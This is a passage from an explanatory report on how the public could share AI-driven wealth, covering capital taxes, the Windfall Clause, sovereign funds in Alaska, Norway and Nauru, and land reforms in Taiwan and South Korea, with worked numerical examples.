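With β at 0.96, a common estimate, the best rate is 4%. A more patient society would take less and let the capital grow.

If utility is logarithmic, the best tax rate does not depend on the speed of growth. Faster growth makes it more rewarding to leave capital in place, but it also makes people in the future richer, so they need extra wealth less, and these two effects cancel exactly. If extra consumption loses its value more quickly than this assumes as people get richer, the second effect is larger. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the best rate is then about 11% when capital grows by 20% a year before tax.

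These rates apply to the whole stock of capital. If $100 of capital grows to $115 in a year, a 4% tax takes $4.60, nearly a third of that year's profit. Korinek and Lockwood think a corporate income tax could be adapted for the purpose, although current ones let companies deduct depreciation and interest, which leaves the normal return mostly untaxed.

The model leaves out the main practical difficulty, which is that a government that depended on one taxpayer for all its revenue might not be able to make that taxpayer pay. In the model, the AI entity invests the same fraction of output whatever the tax and never hides capital, moves it or refuses to pay. The formula is easier to apply to a government or non-profit that runs AI for people's benefit, a case Korinek and Lockwood also discuss. It then becomes a rule to pay out 4% a year and reinvest the rest.

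### Half at once or 5% a year

Suppose an economy has 100 units of capital, which grows by 15% a year because its owners reinvest everything. The public can take half at the start and spend it, take half and hold it, or take 5% of all the capital at the end of each year and spend that. In this example, whatever the public spends reduces the capital stock. The first choice is an extreme case, because an economy could not consume half its data centres at once.

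| | Take half and spend it | Take half and hold it | Take 5% each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public receipts over 20 years | 50 | 0 | 303 |
| Public capital after 20 years | 0 | 818 | 0 |
| Private capital after 20 years | 818 | 818 | 587 |
| Present value of the public's gain, discounted at 15% | 50 | 50 | 64 |

Holding half has the same present value as spending it. The half that is held grows from 50 to 818, but 50 in cash, invested at 15%, would also have become 818.

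The yearly tax brings in 5.75 in the first year and 31 in the last. Its present value passes 50, or half the original capital, in the fourteenth year, although it sounds milder than taking half. If the tax continued indefinitely, its present value would approach 100, all of the original capital, because these owners never withdraw anything and the state takes a share of all their capital every year. It also leaves the least capital in place after 20 years.

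The result changes if 15% is more than investors demand. If they accept 8% and everyone knows that the capital will grow by 15% a year for 20 years, the original 100 would sell for 351. Half of it is worth 176, whether it is sold or held by the public. The 20 years of tax receipts, discounted at 8%, are worth 119, so the yearly tax raises less than taking half of the capital.

### The Windfall Clause

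O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies themselves promise a part of their future income. A company that signed would have to donate a rising fraction of its profit if that profit became enormous compared with world output. O'Keefe and colleagues, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, gave these rates as an illustration:

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Fraction of the profit in this band that the company donates |
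| --- | --- |
| up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| above 10% | 50% |

In a sample calculation for the Windfall Clause, a company earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. It owes $488 billion in total, which is just under 10% of its profit, or about $49 for each of 10 billion people.

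Most companies would pay nothing for a long time. In 2020 Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only company in the second band. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the third. If world output is $120 trillion, the $2 trillion company in the earlier examples would owe nothing on its $100 billion profit, and a company with a $200 billion profit would owe $0.8 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues saw the small early payments as practice, and as evidence in court that the company had meant to be bound.

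The Windfall Clause was supposed to be easy to sign because the windfall was remote and the promise would probably never cost anything. Directors could therefore make it without neglecting their duty to shareholders, and they might gain goodwill from staff and governments. But the promise becomes expensive if the windfall arrives, and a company earning $5 trillion a year could afford a very long legal fight over it. *England & Wales & Windfalls* also warns that differences between English and Delaware law could make the clause hard to enforce in the United Kingdom.

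The clause also bases payments on size rather than rent, so a huge company that earned only a normal return would owe money, while a small monopoly would not. If investors require an 8% return, a new data centre would have to earn 10% before the payment if its owner were in the 20% band, and 16% in the 50% band. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the effect on investment is a valid concern, but they expect any company that large to remain able to invest heavily.

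They suggested several variants. A company could owe shares instead of cash, for example through bonds that turn into shares when a windfall arrives. This would give recipients a lasting stake instead of a yearly claim. The company could also cap what investors receive, as OpenAI did at the time, limiting its first investors to 100 times their money.

In theory, companies had reasons to sign a windfall clause. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, modelled companies racing to deploy powerful AI before it is safe. In the model, companies gained from signing in a wide range of scenarios, especially when the race was more dangerous, and rarely wanted to withdraw later. But no major AI company had committed to one by 2025, according to the outcome of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*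 (AABoyles, 2020).

Work on the idea has since shifted towards government policy. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, described plans for a Windfall Trust, which would look into a fund in which everyone on earth had a share. The Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* instead presents a collection of policies for governments to consider, and does not mention the clause.

Companies now prefer to promise shares. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that Anthropic said in October 2026 it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund within the company, if stockholders approved. At the valuation used earlier, the $87.5 billion stake is worth as much as a yearly payment that starts at $4.4 billion and grows by 3% annually. Under the Windfall Clause, Anthropic would owe $4.4 billion only once it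 earned about $560 billion in a year. The pledge is much larger for now, but its share of profit never rises above 5% unless the company adds to it. Anthropic has left open who will receive the money.

### Taxing capital that can move abroad

A yearly tax works only if the income stays where the government can tax it. In his essay with Patel, Trammell argues that full automation would make a progressive tax on capital essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality, and that the tax would have to be global because capital would move more easily than it does now.

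Owners usually move production abroad by letting a factory wear out and building the next one elsewhere, so the speed of the move depends on how quickly capital grows. Suppose two countries have equal amounts of capital, one raises its tax, and investors then put all their returns into the other. The low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about eight years if the return is 5%, or three years if it is 15%. Depreciation also speeds up the move. AI chips lose about 30% of their value a year, compared with 5% to 10% for older kinds of equipment. At that rate, a country that got no new chips would lose half the value of its stock in two years.

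Trammell gives two further reasons. First, factories today need skilled workers nearby, but robot factories could operate almost anywhere, and some might even operate in international waters or in space, outside every tax system. Second, large countries can now put pressure on tax havens, but their threats would lose force if a haven attracted enough machines for its economy to outgrow theirs. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy.

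Even a global tax would discourage saving. When growth comes from accumulating machines, lower saving reduces the growth rate itself, so the loss compounds. Trammell would accept this to limit inequality, and would tax large inheritances most of all. About half of what people leave to heirs is money they had not got round to spending when they died, so taxing it should discourage saving less.

Albrecht disputed the claim that only a global capital tax would work, and asked who actually bears the burden of taxes. If a country taxes capital and investors withdraw it until their after-tax return matches what they earn elsewhere, they escape the burden, which falls on whatever cannot leave, such as land and any remaining workers.

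Others pointed to consumption taxes. After Tom Holden pressed him on X, Trammell agreed that these could also equalise what people have to spend. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell wrote that a flat consumption tax, paid back in equal amounts, would not discourage saving at all in a fully automated economy. It is also harder to escape, because a government can charge it where the buyer lives, and people move less readily than investments. But it would not stop ownership from concentrating, and Trammell worries about the political power that would bring. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the aim is to share income, for which a flat consumption tax looks better, or to spread power, which requires a tax that rises with wealth or a transfer of the assets themselves.

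A reader commenting on the essay doubts that people will keep the capital at all, because AI systems will know far more than they do about which new investments are valuable. The problem would then be the one in Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, made harder because the AI could choose where to be taxed.

Companies can also shift profits abroad on paper without moving their capital. Mines and oil wells cannot leave the country, yet Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler (2025), in *Extractive windfalls and profit shifting risks*, found that multinationals in these industries book 18% of their profits in tax havens, where they do little real business. Most of their profit stays in the producing countries. AI companies may find shifting easier because they can transfer the rights to a model to a foreign subsidiary by contract. If the public owned a stake in the parent company, it would still receive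 its share of those profits when the company paid them out.

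## Alaska, Norway and Nauru: turning resource money into lasting income

A government that taxes AI profits can save the revenue instead of spending it. Alaska, Norway and the Pacific island of Nauru did this with money from oil and phosphate. Norway's fund is now worth more than $2 trillion, while Nauru lost most of its savings within about 35 years of independence.

Alaska, Norway and Nauru all faced the same problem: resource income stops when the deposit runs out. Suppose an oilfield earns a state $10 billion a year for 20 years and then nothing. If the state spends the money as it arrives, public services lose $10 billion a year when the oil runs out. If it instead spends $5.4 billion a year and invests the other $4.6 billion at 4% above inflation, it will have a $136 billion fund by then. The fund will return $5.4 billion a year, so spending never has to fall. The state has converted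 its oil into financial assets that can pay a steady income.

### How much a fund can pay out

A fund keeps its buying power if it pays out no more than its real return, the return above inflation. If r is the real return and p is the fraction paid out each year, then

**value after n years = starting value × (1 + r − p)ⁿ**

The table applies this to a fund that starts at 100, with all values in today's money.

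| Yearly payout | Value after 50 years if the real return is 4.3% | Value after 50 years if the real return is 3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 191 | 100 |
| 4% | 116 | 61 |
| 5% | 70 | 36 |

Norway's fund earned 4.3% a year from 1998 to 2025 after inflation and costs, according to *Key figures* from Norges Bank Investment Management, the arm of Norway's central bank that runs the fund. At that return, a 5% payout like the one in the Sanders bill would slowly shrink a fund. AI shares might earn more, but a government that sets a payout rule has to guess the return decades in advance.

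### Alaska's protected fund and unprotected income

Alaska's legislators quickly spent an early oil windfall of nearly $900 million (Jones and Marinescu 2022, *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*). In response, voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and similar income into a permanent fund (amendment reproduced in Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*). The state may use the principal, the money originally saved, only for income-producing investments.

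The fund's income has much weaker protection. Dividends and profits from asset sales go into an earnings reserve, which legislators can spend by an ordinary majority vote.

The Alaska Permanent Fund earned $114.5 billion between its first deposit in 1977 and early 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). It paid out $51.4 billion of this and kept the other $63.1 billion. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) put the fund's total value at $91.9 billion in October.

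Alaska began paying residents a yearly dividend in 1982. Under the original formula, officials added up the fund's realised income over five years, took 21% of the total and divided half of that equally among residents. If the fund earned $4 billion a year, the five-year total would be $20 billion and residents would share $2.1 billion, or about $3,060 for each of 685,000 people. Because the formula used five years of income, one bad year could not wipe out the payment. Almost everyone who had lived in Alaska for a year qualified, including children. Jones and Marinescu report that payments ranged from $331 in 1984 to $2,072 in 2015.

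### How the dividend became a yearly budget decision

Oil prices collapsed in 2014, and Alaska, which has no state income tax, soon had a large budget deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which cut each payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the formula in state law guaranteed the full amount. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017, holding that the legislature must approve money for the dividend each year, as it does for other state spending, and that the governor can veto it.

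A 2018 law then let the state withdraw up to 5% of the fund's average value each year (5.25% until mid-2021) to pay for public services as well as dividends. The average covers the first five of the previous six financial years. The law did not set residents' share of this money and left the old dividend formula in statute, so legislators argue about the split every spring.

| Year | Payment per person | Part described as energy relief |
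| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $3,284 | $662 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | none |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | none |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 |

Alaska's dividend fell by 70% between 2022 and 2025, although the fund gained value over those years. A budget bill set the 2025 amount, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025). The dividend cost $685.3 million that year, Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports. That was about 18% of the $3.8 billion the state took from the fund in the same financial year. The $1,000 base payment in 2026 matched the 2025 payment, which was the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation, as Sabbatini notes in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*.

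Since 2020, legislators have approved larger dividends in election years, according to the Juneau Empire. The table fits that pattern, but it covers only five payments, and unusually high oil prices helped pay for the large 2022 dividend.

Alaska's constitution has kept the Permanent Fund's principal intact for 50 years, but it has not given residents a secure claim to the income, because lawmakers can spend that on other things. Payments to people from an AI fund would also compete with schools and hospitals unless the law fixed how the income is divided, and a later legislature could still change that law.

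Alaska's averaging rule does protect the budget from sudden market falls. Suppose the fund has been worth $80 billion for years and then drops by 30% to $56 billion. The state can still withdraw $4 billion at first, which is 7.1% of what is left. As the low years enter the average, the withdrawal limit falls by $240 million a year until it reaches $2.8 billion. The Sanders bill averages over only one year, so its payout would fall much faster.

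Alaska splits the fund into two accounts, which creates another risk. The yearly withdrawal comes from the earnings reserve, so after several bad years the reserve could run out while tens of billions of dollars remained in the principal. The fund's trustees have asked for a single account with a constitutional limit of 5% on withdrawals.

### What the dividend did to work and poverty

People with a guaranteed income might work less. This is hard to test in Alaska because nearly everyone there receives the dividend, so there is no obvious comparison group. Jones and Marinescu built one from a weighted average of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota that matched Alaska's employment rate, industries, ages and education from 1977 to 1981. They then compared this "synthetic Alaska" with the real one from 1982 to 2014.

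The share of people with a job was 0.1 percentage points higher in Alaska, which is effectively no difference. Part-time work was 1.8 points (17%) higher, and the increase seems to have come mainly from married women. To check whether chance could explain the results, Jones and Marinescu repeated the calculation 1,836 times for other states and starting years in which no dividend began. About 94% of these repeat calculations produced a larger employment effect than Alaska's, but only 2% produced a larger effect on part-time work.

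The employment estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3. Studies of lottery winners suggest that the dividend alone should have reduced employment by about 1.7 points, which is well within that range. Jones and Marinescu think that people spending the dividend created jobs, which offset some or all of such a fall. Employment appeared to drop in industries that sell mainly outside the state but hardly changed in those that serve local customers, as one would expect if this spending created local jobs. A separate study compared Alaskan families of different sizes and found that the dividend led people to work less, but that method cannot detect jobs created across the whole state.

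The evidence rules out a mass departure from work when an average family receives about $3,900 a year, but it cannot show what would happen if payments replaced a full wage. Alaska's dividend came from investment returns earned mostly outside the state. A national scheme funded by taxes might boost local jobs less, because taxpayers would have less to spend.

Even a small payment matters to poor households. A family of four received $4,800 in 2026, about 12% of the federal poverty guideline for such a family in Alaska. In 2016 Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska Anchorage estimated that dividends kept roughly 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans, or about 2% to 3% of the population, above the poverty line each year. Such estimates usually assume that people would have earned the same without the dividend, which the employment study makes plausible. Payments have since lost much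 of their buying power, so the effect today is probably smaller.

Equal payments help poor families most, so cutting them hurts those families most. A $1,000 cut per person takes 10% of the income of a family of three living on $30,000, but 1% if the family lives on $300,000. In *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, a newsletter that campaigns for larger dividends, Keithley (2026) adds that most households have little other income from capital. US households in the middle fifth by income averaged about $1,300 from interest, dividends and rent in 2024, compared with $10,200 for the top fifth. Alaska's 2026 dividends came to $3,600 for a family of three.

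### Norway's savings abroad

Norway made its first deposit into its oil fund, just under 2 billion kroner, in 1996. The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Norges Bank Investment Management's *Current market value* shows that about two thirds of the fund's value comes from investment returns, about a quarter from money the government put in, and the rest from changes in the krone's exchange rate.

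Norway puts all of the state's net income from oil and gas into the fund, and only parliament can move money from it to the budget. The state taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and owns direct stakes in many fields, where it pays its share of the costs and receives its share of the income. Companies still drill, partly because they can now deduct investment immediately, as under the cash-flow tax described earlier, and because they can't move an oilfield to a country with lower taxes.

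The fund invests only outside Norway, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*. Spending the oil money at home as it came in would drive up wages and the krone, making it harder for other exporters to compete. Foreign assets also protect the country if its main industry fails, since shares in Japanese carmakers and American drug companies don't lose their value when a Norwegian oilfield closes.

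Norway's fund holds small stakes in many companies. In mid-2026 it owned shares in about 7,100 companies, with an average stake of 1.5% in the world's listed companies. It may not own more than 10% of any listed company, except property companies. At the end of 2025 it held more than 5% of only 68 companies, and its largest stake outside property was 9.2% of Croda, a British chemicals company. Norway can vote at shareholder meetings but controls almost none of these businesses.

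Norway spends the money on public services rather than sending its citizens cheques. Under a government guideline, spending should follow the fund's expected real return over time. The government put that return at 4% in 2001 and lowered it to 3% in 2017, according to the Norwegian Government's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*. Three per cent of the fund is now about 660 billion kroner, or 118,000 kroner for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. The original 2026 budget proposed spending less than that, 579.4 billion kroner, which would cover 26.8% of public spending, according to the Norwegian Government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*.

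Norway has seldom had to make net withdrawals from the fund so far. Oil and gas revenue exceeded the amount used in the budget from 2022 to mid-2026, so the government added money on balance. When that revenue runs out, the cash will have to come from the fund's own income and asset sales. The fund received 443 billion kroner in dividends, interest and rent in 2025, about 2% of its value. A 3% payout would therefore require it to sell roughly 220 billion kroner of assets a year, or about 1% of the fund. The sales would be spread across thousands of companies and many bond markets, so they need not move any single price much.

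### What a 30% fall would do to Norway's budget

A repeat of the 2008 financial crisis would reduce the value of Norway's fund by about 30%, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing*. That would take it from 22,014 billion kroner to about 15,410 billion.

| | Before the fall | After the fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fund value | 22,014 billion kroner | 15,410 billion kroner |
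| 3% of the fund | 660 billion kroner | 462 billion kroner |
| Planned spending of 579 billion kroner, as a share of the fund | 2.6% | 3.8% |

To return to 3% at once, the government would have to cut its withdrawals from the fund by 117 billion kroner, or 20%. The cut is smaller than the market fall because planned spending was below the limit. The guideline lets the government adjust gradually, as it has done after large changes in the past. If it closed the gap in five equal steps, it would spend about 350 billion kroner more than under an immediate cut, or 2.3% of the smaller fund. A weaker krone might also help by raising the value of foreign assets in kroner, and the krone has fallen in several past crises.

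In *The Finance Speech*, the fund's chief executive, Tangen (2026), described a worse case, in which shares lose 80% of their value, as they did in the Great Depression. The fund would then be worth less than 10,000 billion kroner and could support only about 290 billion in spending a year. Tax revenue would probably fall at the same time, while unemployment benefits cost more.

Tangen also said that no country has ever held on to a large financial fortune over time. Norway lost most of an earlier reserve fund, which it wrote into its constitution in 1904 and invested in British, French and German government bonds. After the First World War those supposedly safe bonds were worth far less, and the state closed the fund in 1925. But Britain, another of Tangen's examples, sold its foreign assets to fight two world wars, arguably a proper use of a national reserve.

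### How Nauru lost its phosphate money

Nauru covers 21 square kilometres and once had some of the world's richest phosphate deposits. After independence in 1968 it took over the mines and put part of the income into trusts for the years after the phosphate ran out. By about 1990 the trusts held more than A$1 billion for around 10,000 residents. A 3% payout on A$1 billion would have provided A$30 million a year, or about A$3,000 per resident.

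Most of the money had disappeared by the early 2000s. The government collected no income tax and ran an airline with far more seats than the island could fill. When phosphate revenue fell, it kept spending and covered the gap by borrowing, often from the trusts or against their assets. The trusts had also invested heavily in hotels and office buildings, and Nauru backed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks in 1993. In 2004, after the country failed to repay a loan of about A$230 million from the finance company GE Capital, receivers took over its Australian properties, including Nauru House, a 52-storey tower in Melbourne.

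A government can use up a fund's value by borrowing against it, even while following the payout rule. Suppose a fund of A$1 billion pays out A$30 million a year, but the government spends A$80 million a year and borrows the difference at 8%, with the fund as security. After ten years the fund still holds A$1 billion, but the government owes A$724 million including interest, leaving the country with net savings of A$276 million. A payout rule therefore has to limit borrowing against the fund too. Some supporters of an AI share fund suggest this kind of borrowing to pay dividends without selling shares.

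Nauru started again in 2015 with a new trust, to which Australia, Taiwan and the Asian Development Bank also contributed. The government cannot withdraw money for about 20 years, and donors help oversee the trust. Such rules make it much harder for a government to drain the fund, but give the country less control over its own savings.

### Why an AI share fund would start with more risk

Alaska and Norway received cash and bought assets from willing sellers at market prices. A fund created by a share levy would get its shares free but could not choose them. It would begin with very large stakes in a few companies from one industry, most of them in one country.

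Owning several AI companies would remove less of the risk than it seems to, because their share prices tend to rise and fall together. If each share price typically varies by σ in a year (its standard deviation), and ρ measures how closely the shares move together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly, then a fund divided equally among n companies varies by

**σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)**

If σ is 50% and ρ is 0.6 for AI companies, a fund of ten AI companies varies by 40% a year, and adding another 990 would reduce that only to 39%. A fund of 7,100 companies from every industry, with a ρ of 0.1, varies by 16%. These values of ρ are only illustrative, but they show why the mix of industries matters more than the number of companies.

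Norges Bank Investment Management has estimated that its fund would lose 35% if AI investment disappointed. Its shares, which come from every industry, would lose 53%, while its bonds would gain 10%. An AI share fund would hold no bonds to offset its losses, and its shares would probably lose more than the world average.

Norway's fund is less protected from an AI slump than one might expect, given that it holds shares in 7,100 companies. Technology companies made up 32.2% of the value of its shares in mid-2026, or about 23% of the whole fund. If they halved in value and nothing else changed, the fund would lose about 12% of its value.

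### Whether the public should want to diversify

The usual advice is to own assets that do well when the rest of your income does badly. For Norway, this means avoiding shares in Norwegian companies. Korinek and Lockwood point out that AI shares may rise just as wages fall, so for Americans worried about their jobs, the same advice may mean keeping those shares. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares crash but most people still have their jobs.

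If technology shares tripled and everything else stayed the same, a fund invested like Norway's would gain 46%, while one that owned only technology shares would gain 200%. Selling AI shares to diversify would give up much of the protection they offer against lost wages.

However, AI could replace workers without making today's AI companies rich, which weakens the argument for keeping only AI shares. Competition might drive their prices down, a foreign company might take the lead, or the profits might go to power suppliers and businesses that use AI. A fund that owned shares in all of these would be more likely to own the winners. The public therefore has good reason to keep a large AI holding, but little reason to limit it to a handful of American companies. A fund can also take more risk if it pays an occasional bonus than if it pays for groceries or hospital staff.

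### Diversifying without a large sale

A $7 trillion fund that sold 5% of its remaining AI shares each year, probably enough to push prices down, would need more than 13 years to sell half of them. There are several ways to reduce or avoid such sales:

- **Reinvesting dividends.** If the companies paid dividends of 1%, the fund could buy $70 billion of other assets a year. After ten years these purchases would equal only a tenth of its original value, and citizens would have received nothing.
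- **Swapping shares with other funds.** This needs no cash, but the other funds must want more AI shares. Norway's entire share portfolio is worth only about a quarter of $7 trillion, and its 10% limit would stop it from accepting large stakes.
- **Trading returns by contract.** A bank could pay the fund the return on a world share index in exchange for the return on its AI shares. The bank would normally protect itself by selling AI shares, so much of the pressure on prices would remain.
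- **Taking smaller stakes in more companies.** A 10% stake in companies worth $70 trillion has the same value as half of a $14 trillion sector. Baker's plan for non-voting shares in every corporation would produce a diversified holding from the first day.

The fourth approach solves the problem most fully, but it takes shares from companies that may gain nothing from AI, which weakens the moral case for the levy.

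A government could also copy Norway more directly by taxing AI profits in cash and investing the money around the world. If it saved $100 billion a year for 20 years at a real return of 4.3%, the fund would reach about $3.1 trillion. A 3% payout would give each of 340 million people about $271 a year. This approach requires no share levy or forced sale, but people who lose their jobs in the first few years would get nothing from the fund. The government could use some of the tax revenue to help them immediately, but the fund would later be smaller.

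In *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, Schena (2026), a scholar of sovereign wealth funds, argues that such a fund would need consensus, discipline and strong governance, and thinks all three are scarce in Washington. The US government already holds stakes in companies, acquired in deals worth $27 billion, but no rule reserves the income from them for any particular purpose. Alaska's experience suggests that without such a rule, money meant for citizens will gradually go to other parts of the budget.

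### Is human data like oil?

Sanders argues that the public produced the training data, which suggests a comparison with publicly owned oil. The comparison supports a claim about fairness, but it is a weaker legal basis for a fund.

Alaska and Norway had legal rights over their oil before any company drilled, so they could set the terms of access. No government owns the internet text used to train AI. Some of it belongs to authors and publishers who can sue for payment, some is free for anyone to use, and much of it comes from people in other countries.

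Data also differs from oil because using it does not use it up, so a thousand companies can train models on the same book. Radio spectrum is a closer match, since it never runs out and governments already charge companies to use it. But governments can charge for spectrum because they can exclude companies that do not pay, which would be much harder with text that companies have already copied.

The strongest reason to save oil money is that it will eventually stop, which may not be true of AI profits. If the leading companies earn high profits for only a decade before competitors catch up, a government would be wise to save much of the revenue, as with oil. If AI keeps producing large profits indefinitely, a government could spend the tax revenue each year without leaving later generations worse off. It might still want a fund in case companies move their profits abroad or a future government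 cuts the tax.

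## Land reforms: transferring the land or guaranteeing a share of the crop

Governments have probably redistributed farmland more often than any other productive asset. After the Second World War, Taiwan and South Korea transferred wealth to tenants by making them the owners of the fields they worked. The Indian state of West Bengal instead protected tenants' income from each harvest. It left the land with its owners but guaranteed tenants a secure lease and a larger share of the crop.

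### Taiwan's three land laws

The Nationalist government that fled to Taiwan in 1949 had just lost mainland China to Communists who promised land to the peasants. It wanted supporters in the countryside, and by 1953 it had passed three land laws:

- A rent cap, in 1949. Tenants had paid an average of 56.8% of their crop the year before. The law limited rents to 37.5% of the yearly yield, fixed in advance for each grade of land, and required written leases of at least six years.
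- A sale of public land, from 1951. Most of this land had belonged to Japanese owners, especially sugar companies. The price was 2.5 times the yearly crop, payable in crops in 20 half-yearly instalments.
- "Land to the tiller", in 1953. Landlords could keep about 3 hectares of average rice land or 6 hectares of dry land. The state bought the rest and sold it to the tenants who farmed it, again for 2.5 times the yearly crop over ten years, with 4% interest. Buyers could not resell for ten years unless they finished paying early.

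The table follows a tenant whose plot yields 1,000 kg of rice a year. It leaves out land tax, which the new owner had to pay.

| | Tenant's yearly payment | Present value of all payments at 8% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the rent cap | 568 kg | 7,100 kg |
| Under the rent cap | 375 kg | 4,690 kg |
| Buying under land to the tiller | 308 kg for ten years, then nothing | 2,070 kg |

The rent cap was worth about 2,400 kg of rice to this tenant, and the purchase about 2,600 kg more. Nearly half of the gain came from limiting the landlord's income, before the tenant bought the land. But a later government could have raised the cap more easily than it could have taken back the land.

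Landlords received 70% of their compensation in bonds and 30% in shares of state-owned industrial companies. *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961* (Kim and Wang, 2024) describes both as undervalued and reports that local elites soon acquired the shares. The official magazine Taiwan Today gave a more favorable account, in which most former landlords became merchants and industrialists. One of them, Hung Yuan, sold 30 hectares, opened a shop and earned more from textiles than he had from land. But research cited by Kim and Wang found that families prominent before the war, not the landlords paid in shares, dominated the companies' boards after 1954.

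The reforms redistributed 24% of Taiwan's farmland. In the typical township, the proportion of farm households that owned all their land rose from 32% to 64%.

### Whether ownership raised Taiwan's harvests

Rice yields rose by more than 40% between 1950 and 1961, and many historians attributed much of the increase to land reform. Kim and Wang tested this by comparing about 250 townships. Townships that redistributed more land also differed in other ways, such as access to railways, so simply comparing their harvests would be misleading. Kim and Wang therefore looked for differences that determined how much land each township redistributed but should not otherwise have affected its later harvests.

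For the sale of public land, they used the share of each township's land that Japanese owners had held in 1941. For land to the tiller, which took land from holdings above 3 hectares, they compared townships with many holdings just above that limit to townships with many just below it.

In the average township, the sale of public land covered 8% of the farmland and raised rice yields by about 6%, a sixth of their growth over the period. The land-to-the-tiller reform covered twice as much land but had no measurable effect on yields.

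The difference likely arose because buyers of public land gained the freedom to choose their crops, which other tenants already had. The sugar company had lent farmers money and required them to grow cane in return. Once they owned the land, many planted a second rice crop instead. A county government reported in 1954 that farmers used only 6% of the company's former land there for cane.

Unlike the sale of public land, land to the tiller reduced the median farm in an average township, from about 0.5 hectares to 0.2. Kim and Wang calculate that a farm this small would grow 480 kg of rice a year, too little to feed one adult, but they use the calories in cooked rice, which is mostly water. Dry rice has nearly three times as many calories per kilogram, so the farm could probably feed about two adults, but not a whole household. Some people had to find other work, and the reform moved women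 in particular into manufacturing, especially textiles.

The form of Taiwan's rents may also help explain the result. Tenants owed a fixed quantity of rice, so they already kept any extra rice they grew. The rent cap made them richer but gave them no new reason to work harder, and research that Kim and Wang cite found it had little effect on productivity. Buying the land didn't change the reward for an extra day of weeding either. Owning it could still encourage long-term improvements, such as better irrigation, but six-year leases had already made tenants somewhat more secure.

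Kim and Wang attribute most of the growth in yields to other causes. Farmers almost doubled their use of chemical fertiliser, much of it paid for with American aid, and planted new rice varieties that raised yields by 10% to 20% in trials. But a comparison between townships cannot detect benefits that reached the whole island. If land reform kept the government in power or prevented a rural revolt, even townships where little land changed hands gained.

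### How inflation changed who paid in South Korea and Japan

South Korea's 1950 reform also set a ceiling of about 3 hectares. Landlords received bonds worth 150% of a year's crop, while buyers paid 30% of the crop each year for five years, according to the study guide Fiveable. In *Land Reform in Korea, 1950*, Shin reports that more than 1.6 million farmers received 577,000 *chungbo*, or about a third of a hectare each. The total was only about 70% of the planned area. Many landlords had sold land privately before the government could take it.

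On paper, buyers paid the same amount that landlords received, but inflation made the two amounts differ in real value. K-Developedia, an archive of South Korea's development, reports that the government bought the land at forced prices below the market rate, that the Korean War then delayed the payments to landlords, and that high inflation destroyed much of the real value of their bonds.

The government can gain from inflation when farmers deliver grain and landlords are paid in money. Suppose, as an extreme example, that prices double every year. A farmer who harvests 1,000 kg of grain a year delivers 300 kg of it to the government each year for five years, or 1,500 kg in all. The landlord gets five equal annual payments in money, each worth 300 kg at the prices of the day the bonds were issued. After inflation, the payments buy only 150 kg, 75 kg, 38 kg, 19 kg and 9 kg, or 291 kg in total.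 The landlord therefore receives about a fifth of what the farmer delivered, and the government keeps the other 1,200 kg or so.

If the buyer's instalments are also fixed in money, the buyer keeps the gain instead. This happened in Japan after the war, when the landlords' cash bonds became nearly worthless. Taiwan Review, an official magazine, wrote that the arrangement "looked almost like confiscation". Taiwan avoided this by promising landlords quantities of crops, so inflation did not reduce what the bonds could buy. A government that pays for AI shares in bonds could promise a fixed number of dollars, an amount that rises with prices or, as with Taiwan's crops, an amount linked to what the asset produces.

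K-Developedia reports that the ownership limits later held back large-scale farming in South Korea and contributed to slow productivity growth. A rule that worked well for spreading ownership among small farmers in 1950 can hinder farming once tractors are cheap and the farmers' children want to move to Seoul.

### Zimbabwe after 2000

Zimbabwe redistributed land violently and without planning who would finance the new farmers. In 2000 about 4,500 commercial farmers, most of them white, held much of the best land, largely because colonial governments had taken it from black Zimbabweans. That February voters rejected a new constitution that would have let the state take farmland without paying for it. Veterans of the independence war and supporters of the ruling party then occupied farms, often by force, and the government made the occupations official policy. It settled roughly 170,000 households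 on the land over the next decade. Hundreds of thousands of farm workers and their relatives lost jobs or homes.

Production collapsed. Farmers had sold about 237 million kg of tobacco, the main export crop, in 2000, but they sold only about 49 million kg in 2008. Several causes overlapped:

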